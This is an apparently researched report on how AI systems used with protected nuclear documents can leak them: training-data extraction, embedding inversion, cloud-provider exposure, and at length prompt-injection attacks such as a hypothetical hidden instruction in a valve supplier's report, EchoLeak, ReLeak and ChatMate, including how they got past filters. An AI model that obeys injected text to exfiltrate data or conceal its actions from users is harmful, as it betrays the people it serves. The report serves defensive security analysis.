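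In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), the study of image generators that Guerra and Khlaaf cite, Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred pictures from Stable Diffusion after trying the 350,000 that occurred most often in its training data. Experiments on text models have also recovered training data from outputs alone, in much larger quantities. The books recovered whole are famous ones with passages copied all over the web, so the evidence does not show that every document in a training set is recoverable. A withheld reactor report has no such copies, but repeated passes over the same few documents during fine-tuning may have the same effect. None of these experiments used nuclear documents, but the risk is probably serious for a model fine-tuned on protected reports and small for a general model trained on one of them once.

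### Repeated attempts and false passages

Suppose that one attempt yields a certain passage with probability *p*. All of *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At *p* = 0.001, the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a hundred attempts, 63% in a thousand and 95% in three thousand. A thousand attempts of 100 tokens each produce roughly as much text as a novel, which costs very little to generate. The formula applies only if the model's answers vary, because a service that always returns the most likely answer would give the same one every time.

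An attacker can recover a longer document one passage at a time, using each recovered passage as the prompt for the next. For ten consecutive passages, each with *p* = 0.001, this takes about 10,000 attempts on average. The chance of all ten appearing in one answer is only 10⁻³⁰, because the probabilities multiply.

An attacker who has stolen the weights can do even better by calculating the probabilities directly and searching for the most likely text. Cooper and colleagues report that this search often produces a near-exact copy of a passage at their threshold on the first try.

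These calculations assume that the attacker already knows the words just before the passage. That would be a large obstacle for most secret documents, but it is a smaller one for licensing documents, because a report's redacted public version supplies the text leading up to each redaction, which is the kind of prompt these experiments use. Nobody appears to have tested whether such prompts can recover the redacted text from a model trained on the full version.

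The attacker also has to recognise which output is genuine. Researchers can compare a model's output with the real book, but an attacker seeking an unknown document has no original to check against. If *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts contain one true passage on average and 999 false ones, and language models are good at writing plausible false ones. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced pages with the right characters, setting and events, but no matching passage long enough to count as extraction. An invented fuel specification would be just as fluent, and an engineer might not notice anything wrong.

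Even a good test for genuine text makes many errors when genuine text is rare. If one output in a thousand is genuine, a test that accepts 99% of genuine passages and 1% of invented ones would accept about ten invented passages for every genuine one. An accepted passage would therefore have only about a 9% chance of being genuine. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-2. Two thirds of the passages they suspected were memorised were not confirmed as such, and they needed OpenAI to check the training data.

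Attackers have some ways around this. They can look for an answer that keeps recurring, although models also repeat common mistakes. They can also compare the model with one that was not trained on the documents, or check whether a number is physically possible. If the secret is short, they may not need to generate text at all. A missing three-digit value has only a thousand possibilities, and an attacker who can see the model's probabilities can score every one. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues used this kind of search to recover credit card and social security numbers from a small model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Design values are often short too, so they may be easier to recover than the reports that contain them.

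A wrong value could be worse than none for a weapons programme or a saboteur. Recovered text is most useful to someone who already knows enough to test it, such as a rival vendor or a state with its own reactor engineers.

### One set of weights for every reader

A model can reveal restricted training data to a user who isn't attacking it, because every user queries the same weights. The weights combine what the model learned from one document with everything else it learned, and they don't record that a certain value came from a report that only twelve people may read.

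An organisation that fine-tunes one model on the files of several restricted groups may therefore give each group's information to all the others. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems, says that when every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond has an interest in making this claim because his firm sells an alternative, but the technical point is right. An analyst who works on Iraq does not need to know the names of informants in Asia, but could get them by asking such a model.

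The American military may be about to take this risk. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan for AI companies to train special versions of their models on classified information in a secure data centre. The department would still own the data. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead policy work at Google and OpenAI, did not expect the information to reach the public, but warned that staff without the right clearance could see it if the whole department shared one model.

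Instructing the model not to discuss certain subjects with certain users only makes an answer less likely, and the experiments on commercial models show how unreliable refusals can be. Training a separate model for each group is safer, but it becomes unwieldy when people belong to several groups. Ten restricted projects allow 1,023 combinations of access, each of which might need its own model. Retrieval avoids this problem if the software checks permissions on every search, though an attacker may still be able to make an assistant reveal what it retrieves.

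### Removing or disguising the documents

The simplest defence is to remove duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. Deduplication takes little effort and can improve the model. But software that looks for identical passages will miss a design value that appears in a table in one report and in a sentence in another. Removing duplicates also does nothing about repeated passes over the same documents during fine-tuning.

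Another method changes the training itself. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open Swiss models, used a technique called Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model is never trained to predict the complete passage, so it has trouble reciting it. *Apertus* tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each, and the finished models reproduced them no better than passages they had never seen. This is strong evidence against verbatim extraction but weaker evidence that facts are protected, because the model still learns from all the other tokens, and these may include a design value that appears in differently worded sentences.

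Some nuclear engineers hope to train on synthetic data instead, meaning text written by a model. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (Anwar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn technical documents into questions and answers. The team, from the utility Ontario Power Generation, used a public textbook on CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. A model summarised each part of the text, and then a model wrote questions and answers from the summary and the original. The team presents the method as a way to protect privacy, because the new text is generated by software "rather than extracted directly from classified or sensitive sources".

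Their own examples undermine this claim. One answer lists the voltages of a plant's direct-current supply as 48, 220/250 and 400 volts, which come from a public textbook, so the team revealed no secrets. But the method is meant to preserve technical detail, so it would also preserve proprietary values if a company applied it to an internal manual. It might even make them easier to recover. Allen-Zhu and Li found in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023) that a model trained on a single description of each of many invented people could answer few questions about them, but a model trained on several differently worded descriptions of each person could answer most. A set of questions and answers gives a model the same kind of variety. The pipeline also used Microsoft's Azure services to extract the text and index its meaning, so a company that copied it exactly would send the original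 documents to the cloud before training began.

In a second study from the same utility, *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch in house, on one graphics processor, again using only the CANDU textbook. This keeps the documents away from an AI provider, but it would not stop a user from extracting them from the finished model. The model learned nuclear vocabulary, but its sentences were sometimes incoherent. A useful model needs far more text than one organisation is likely to have, so most organisations start from a model that someone else has trained.

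Unlearning is an attempt to remove information from a model after training. The only certain method is to delete the document and train again without it, which is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but extremely expensive for a large one. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information may still be there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With methods that also tried to keep the model useful, the model retained an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget. This rose to 83% when they stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware. An organisation that finds a protected report in its training data should therefore withdraw the model and retrain it without the report, rather than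 rely on unlearning to contain the spill.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

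Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

This means that adding or removing one record can't make any result much more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise.

The definition also limits what an attacker can learn. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a particular record was in the training set by at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 for ε = 2. At that setting, an attacker who was 50% sure beforehand could become at most 88% sure, and one who was 0.1% sure could reach only about 0.7%. The limit holds for any method of attack, including those not yet invented.

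In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained this way from the start, with ε = 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. Google's researchers prompted it with 50 tokens from its training documents and detected no memorisation. But the noise reduced the model's quality, which Google judged comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, against about 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

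A nuclear company could limit the loss of performance from differential privacy by starting with a capable model trained on public text and using differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on protected documents. Li, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) that this can work nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on some language tasks. It works best with many records, because the noise needed to hide one record matters much less when there are a million records than when there are two hundred.

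The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages. A long safety report would fill hundreds of these, and an important design value might appear in many of them. If a value appears in *k* records, the maximum factor by which the attacker's odds can grow rises from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). With ε = 2 and only five records, the odds could grow by a factor of about 22,000. The real leak may be much smaller, but a guarantee this loose is practically worthless. Google describes the same weakness in VaultGemma, which can generally supply a fact that many training sequences contain, although a fact found in only one sequence has essentially no effect on its answers.

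A company could instead treat everything about one reactor project as a single record. That would protect a value however often the project's documents repeated it, as long as no other project's documents contained it. But few companies have more than a handful of projects, and with so few, hiding a whole project would take so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing specific to any of them. Engineers would have to look up a project's design values in its documents.

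## Can an attacker make an AI assistant reveal the documents it can read?

Retrieval keeps a project's design values out of a model's weights, but it puts whole passages of protected documents into the model's context whenever someone asks a relevant question. An attacker can then get the text by influencing what the assistant does with those passages, or by stealing the index they came from, without having to extract partly memorised text from the model.

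### From a document to an answer

As at Idaho, indexing software splits documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. The index stores each embedding with its passage, the file's name and, in a well-designed system, a list of the people who may open the file.

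When an engineer asks a question, the same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers too. Software then scores each passage by how closely its list, *d*, matches the question's list, *q*. A common score is the cosine similarity,

(*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖),

which is close to 1 when the lists point in almost the same direction. The highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten of them, go into the context, and the model writes its answer.

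The score depends only on meaning, so a passage from a restricted report is as easy to find as one from a training leaflet unless another part of the system checks who is asking. The model also receives the instructions, the question and the passages as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts, but only the model's training makes it likely to treat a sentence in a retrieved report as information rather than as a command.

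### Losing the permissions

A file server checks a user's rights every time the user opens a file. The software that builds an assistant's index usually reads the server through an account that can open everything, since it would otherwise miss documents. If the software copies the text without the access lists, every user of the assistant can get passages from every file. It can also copy the lists correctly but fail to update them when an engineer moves to another project.

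Permission-limited retrieval prevents this. Before any passage reaches the model's context, ordinary software checks whether the person asking currently has permission to open the file, and discards the passage if not. The wording of a question can't get around this check, because the model plays no part in it. If the permissions are correct and the software works, the assistant can't show users anything from a file they couldn't have opened themselves. Idaho's database connector works this way.

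Permissions are often wrong, though. Few employees would come across a folder that somebody shared with the whole company years ago by browsing, but a search by meaning finds it at once. The software can also fail, as it did in early 2026 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office email and documents. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the assistant used emails marked confidential in Sent Items and Drafts folders, although employers had set a policy to keep such material out of its answers. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and on 3 February Microsoft issued an advisory attributing it to a code error. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed Copilot had summarised such emails. There is no sign that it showed one person's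 mail to another. But a plant that relied on markings to keep Safeguards Information away from an assistant could have had a spill this way without any attacker.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, but a company that stores it less securely than the original document may expose the document's text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, describes software that reconstructs text from a stolen embedding. It guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares the two embeddings, and revises the guess to make them more similar. After many rounds, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 24 words) exactly. It also recovered patients' names from the embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word, but a design value can fit in a short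 passage.

The method requires access to the embedding model, which is easy to get when the model is a standard commercial product, as it was at Idaho. Jha, Zhang and colleagues found in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that an attacker without this access can still learn something by translating the stolen embeddings into those of another model.

Reconstruction matters most when a thief gets the embeddings without the passages. This could happen if a company keeps its documents on site but sends embeddings to an outside search service, believing that nothing protected has left. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise spoiled the reconstruction while barely affecting search, but this doesn't guarantee protection against an attack designed to cope with noise. An embedding should have the same protection as the passage it represents.

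### A hidden instruction in a supplier's report

Suppose an attacker breaks into the email of a small company that makes valves for a nuclear plant. The attacker adds a few sentences to a routine test report, written in white type on a white page and addressed to any AI software that reads it. The company sends the report to the plant, where a clerk files it in the document system and software indexes it.

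Weeks later, an engineer asks the assistant why a certain pump has been vibrating. The search returns the valve report, along with a proprietary analysis of the pump that the engineer is entitled to read. The model follows the hidden sentences and uses its web tool to open an address on the attacker's server, with figures from the analysis written into the address. The engineer sees a sensible answer about the vibration.

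Permission-limited retrieval does nothing here, because the engineer may open both documents. Other controls could break the chain at each step.

| Step | Control that would break it | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| The report enters the document system | Screening for hidden text; a separate index for outside documents | Screening misses instructions written as ordinary prose |
| The search returns it with the protected analysis | A rule against reading outside documents and protected files for the same answer | Engineers lose answers that need both |
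| The model follows the instruction | A design in which the model that reads documents can't use tools | Some tasks no longer work |
| The web tool carries the figures out | A list of approved destinations, human approval, or a network with no route to the internet | An approved service may pass the request on; people approve requests without reading them |

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside a "lethal trifecta". An assistant that lacks even one of the three is much harder to exploit. Untrusted content is probably the hardest for a nuclear plant to give up, because so much of the plant's engineering record comes from suppliers.

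The attacker also needs the search to return the planted passage. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five texts per question in a database of millions and got the model to give the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They knew the questions in advance, which a real attacker would not. But someone posing as a valve supplier can guess fairly well what engineers will ask about the supplier's valves.

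### EchoLeak and its successors

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email with hidden instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search pulled in the email. The instructions made Copilot copy sensitive details from the employee's other documents into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

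The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier looked for injected commands, but the email was worded as a normal request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages.

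Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). An earlier Copilot flaw could be exploited in much the same way. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

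In June 2026, researchers published another attack, SearchLeak, which could steal emails, security codes and confidential files from Microsoft 365 Copilot users after a single click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains that it combined a prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw. The Next Web reported that it worked despite the extra guardrails in the business version of Copilot's search.

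*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes ChatMate, an attack that appeared in August. When a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, the document opens a live channel through which the attacker can send prompts and read the replies. This would be particularly useful to a spy, who could see what information is available and ask follow-up questions instead of having to decide in advance what to ask for, as EchoLeak required.

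On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that needed no click. The team that had found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, discovered them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that each began with an email the user never opened. In one, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In another, Copilot saved the data in a link inside a new document, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. The third used Copilot's ability to run code and got around the restrictions meant to keep that code off the network. Microsoft fixed the code flaw in September but took until mid-November to fix the other two, at least 83 days after Cato had reported them, and Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made."

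Each repair blocked one way of sending data out, but new abilities such as creating files and running code opened others. The customer may also be unable to see the data leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to a user's Gmail account. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The provider's computers sent the request containing the data, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have detected the leak.

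Security researchers showed that all these attacks were possible, but not that anyone was using them. No victims are known, although a victim would have had little chance of noticing. Outsiders also scrutinise Copilot far more than the nuclear industry's specialised tools, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Neutron, Gamma2 or Gordian.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with help from AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Contestants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment, that an AI agent would read during a task. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide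 this from the user in its final message.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. However, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 39% in a hundred attempts and 92% in five hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so this overstates the risk somewhat. In another Gray Swan test, which Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude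 Opus 4.5 (2025), attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The last figure would have been 99% if the attempts had been independent. It was lower evidently because almost every attack failed on some tasks, while a few attempts were enough on others.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates are hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to redirect a model partway through 85 recorded tasks. Shade had trained against Claude models, so a low success rate against another company's model may be partly due to that training.

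### Harmless answers that give away a secret

An assistant can also reveal information through answers that don't look secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the context of eight commercial models and told each model never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The team then gave the models unrelated tasks, such as listing random numbers of the same length, and used a small model called a decoder to work out the secret from the answers.

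The team did not need a victim's secrets to train the decoder. They put secrets of their own choosing into the same commercial model and trained the decoder on how the model's answers varied with the secret. They saw only the text that any paying customer would see.

With two-digit secrets, the best attacks recovered every number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by guessing. With eight digits, the best attack recovered 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by guessing. These figures are for the task and decoder that worked best in each case. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable when secrets had four or more digits.

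Fairoze and colleagues think the cause is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. Suppose the secret is one of the hundred values from 00 to 99, and the model never writes it but chooses evenly among the others. After *n* numbers, about 99 × 0.99^*n* of the other values will, on average, be missing by chance. That is 36 values after a hundred numbers but only 0.004 after a thousand, so a value still missing by then is almost certainly the secret. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so the decoder has to learn each model's pattern.

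Further tests mostly supported this explanation. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. Models that avoided the secret more strongly also leaked more, although this mainly reflects the difference between the resistant models and the rest. Telling a model more forcefully to keep a secret can also make the secret easier to recover. With Opus, the decoder got about 5% of digits right under a terse confidentiality instruction, no better than guessing, and 64% under a long and emphatic one. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording.

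The effect is weaker for information other than numbers. The team gave Opus a random selection of facts about one user and asked it for routine writing. A decoder then predicted whether a particular fact, such as a health condition, had been in the context. It marked as present 64% of the facts that had been there and 32% of those that had not. This is better than chance but would often mislead a spy.

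Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave models a secret word, forbade them to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story. A second copy of the model then had to pick which of two stories went with the word. For five of the seven models, the second copy was right 64–79% of the time, against 50% by chance, though no story contained the word. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models strayed so far from the subject that the second copy usually picked the wrong story, which also reveals information about the word. But when the models wrote five-paragraph essays, the guesses were close to chance for four of the five models tested.

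A chapter of a safety analysis is more like those essays than a story or a list of random numbers, and open-ended tasks also leaked almost nothing in the digit experiments. The attacker must also know the secret's length and be able to question the assistant repeatedly. Nobody has yet recovered a paragraph of a confidential report this way. The danger is more realistic for a reactor vendor's customer chatbot that holds a short design value and an instruction not to disclose it. The vendor should leave the value out of the context.

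Fairoze and colleagues also tried a deliberate version, which is prompt injection with a disguised output. An injected instruction made a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number as counts of punctuation marks. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 of its trials and Gemini never did, so a filter that searched for the number would have caught nearly all of the Opus trials and none of the Gemini ones.

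### Filters and training

Developers can filter the model's inputs for injected instructions and its outputs for secrets. They can also train the model to ignore commands in documents. These measures stop careless attackers and probably explain much of the difference between the best and worst models in the Gray Swan contest, but they don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) how misleading the usual tests of such defences can be. They examined twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks. In the original tests of most of these, almost no attacks got through, but those tests largely used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using software that proposed many candidate texts, scored how close each one came to working, and improved the best.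 These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a contest with about 500 participants, people defeated every defence they attacked.

If a plant's assistant is a commercial product, an attacker may be able to buy the same product and try thousands of versions of an attack on it without the plant noticing. Trying that many on the plant's own assistant would probably be detected. A customised system that runs only inside the plant would be harder to practise against unless someone stole a copy.

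### Separating instructions from data

A more ambitious approach is to assume that the model may obey a hidden instruction and to limit what can happen if it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to summarise a pump's maintenance history and email the summary to a colleague, Ana. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ana. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.

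Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. Before any tool runs, the software checks these labels against the organisation's rules. An instruction hidden in a valve report can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or a recipient to the email, because the model that wrote the program never read the report.

This guarantees that the system takes only permitted actions and sends data only to permitted places, provided that the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. It also covers only the routes that the designers recognised data could leave by. An EchoLeak-style attack could still work if they treated displaying an image as harmless and let the browser load it without a check.

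CaMeL makes an assistant moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. CaMeL has most trouble when the next step depends on what a document says, as when an engineer asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests. Somebody must also write the rules, and if the system keeps asking users to approve exceptions, they will soon approve everything.

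Tracking data by origin can also contain the kind of leakage that Fairoze and colleagues found. If the second model reads a protected analysis, the software can treat everything it then writes as protected, even if the words look harmless, and refuse to send it to anyone who isn't allowed to open the analysis. A filter that inspects only the words can't do this. But an assistant that followed the rule strictly would mark almost every useful answer as protected, and someone would have to review each one before engineers could send it to a supplier.

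## Can information escape through the AI provider or its suppliers?

Tracking data by origin limits what an assistant can send, but it doesn't restrict the people who run the computers it runs on. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can copy a protected report from a disk or a log without using the model. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, warn that AI systems will process growing amounts of sensitive and even export-controlled data, including at plants that use AI only for office work. They add that a thief with AI tools can make sense of much more stolen data than before.

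### What a provider keeps

OpenAI's published terms from late 2026 differ greatly between versions of its service. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Deleting a conversation does not delete copies of files that ChatGPT saved separately.

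Companies that build their own tools usually connect to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse, and does not train its models on them.

| What the customer sends | How long OpenAI normally keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary ChatGPT conversation | Up to 30 days |
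| Question sent through the API | Usually 30 days |
| Files, search indexes and fine-tuning jobs | Until the customer deletes them |
| Question under a zero-retention agreement | Not kept, with some exceptions |

A zero-retention agreement with OpenAI does not cover uploaded files, search indexes or fine-tuning jobs. If a reactor vendor with such an agreement built a retrieval system with OpenAI's own tools, its whole document library would stay on OpenAI's computers until somebody deleted it. The vendor could avoid this by keeping the index on its own machines and sending only the passages needed for each answer.

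After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption from logging for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever an automated classifier flags as a possible breach of its rules. Questions about uranium enrichment or explosives are presumably among the most likely to be flagged, so a reviewer could see some of a nuclear customer's most sensitive text.

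A court can override all these retention periods. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes an order in the newspaper's copyright lawsuit that required the company to keep even conversations that users had deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. If an engineer had pasted a controlled drawing into a personal account in June 2025 and deleted it that afternoon, OpenAI would have kept a copy. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but a month later OpenAI still held some conversations from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open.

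In January 2026 a federal judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations from earlier years. Anonymising a conversation removes names and addresses, but probably not details such as a reactor's operating temperature.

Some customer data also reaches companies other than the AI provider. For some regional traffic, OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt customers' requests. If a customer connects the model to an outside tool, the tool's owner keeps the data the tool receives under its own policy. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed the use of OpenAI's developer website, and stolen API customers' names and email addresses. The attacker did not get any prompts, but a spy could use such a list to choose people to deceive at a nuclear company.

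Other providers have been much more careless. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in readable form. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.

### Who maintains the government clouds

Idaho and Sandia use government clouds partly because these are meant to give stricter control over where data is held and who can access it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Some of these systems held the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

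Defense Department rules allowed only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to access such data. To comply, Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". To make a repair, an engineer in China would meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort pasted into the government system.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but treated technical skills as desirable rather than required. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that if someone ran a harmful program with a name like that of a routine repair, escorts "would have no idea". An engineer working for Chinese intelligence could therefore have got an escort to install something that let others in, and would not have needed to read any documents.

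Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it reviewed their requests internally. Erickson argued that these staff could have disrupted only a limited range of systems and that the escort at least provided a recording and a witness. ProPublica found no attack made this way but noted that one would be hard to detect.

Within days Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. ProPublica then found that such engineers had also worked on a less sensitive government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft promised similar steps there. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use staff in China for federal customers. Google said its staff met the government's citizenship and location requirements.

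Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. A customer who relied on the plan could not have known to ask about them.

The Defense Department has since barred cloud companies from using staff in China, ProPublica reports. Escorts must now understand the technology they supervise, and companies must log the commands that escorts run for foreign engineers. Engineers from countries that the department does not consider adversaries may still do such work. These rules apply to the department's own contracts, so they would not automatically protect a reactor vendor's cloud account. It is unclear whether engineers in China ever worked on systems that held nuclear documents.

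Government approval does not guarantee that a supplier's service is secure. In March 2026 ProPublica described a five-year federal review of GCC High, a Microsoft office software service for sensitive government data that the Energy Department uses. Reviewers at FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, asked for diagrams showing where data were encrypted on their way between servers, but never got the detail they wanted, even for email. They reported that they lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved the service anyway, largely because so many agencies already used it.

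Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and that the service met federal requirements. The reviewers did not find that data had leaked. GCC High is separate from Azure Government, where Idaho ran its drafting tool, so the reviewers' doubts about GCC High don't directly apply to that tool. But FedRAMP approval does not prove that an independent expert traced the path a nuclear company's documents would take.

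An outsider can gain even more control than a maintenance engineer by breaking into a cloud's control plane, the software administrators use to create virtual machines, set permissions and manage storage. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), cited one source who said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane.

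Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. It runs applications that manage maintenance, personnel records and stocks of bombs and missiles. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything. Because of the discovery, the Air Force stopped moving applications to the platform, and staff could not update those already there, even though the industry had just disclosed a batch of serious software flaws.

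The breach is relevant because a cloud-hosted AI system depends on the same sort of controls, although no AI model is known to have been involved and nothing links the breach to nuclear data. An intruder with full control could copy the disk that holds a retrieval index, or create an account with permission to read it. Encrypting stored files with keys held outside the cloud would help, but the text normally has to be decrypted before a model can process it.

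### Staff who use public chatbots

Contracts and approved clouds offer no protection if an employee uses a public chatbot instead. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had put sensitive government documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The agency helps defend federal networks and American infrastructure against hackers. The documents concerned contracts and were marked "for official use only", but none was classified.

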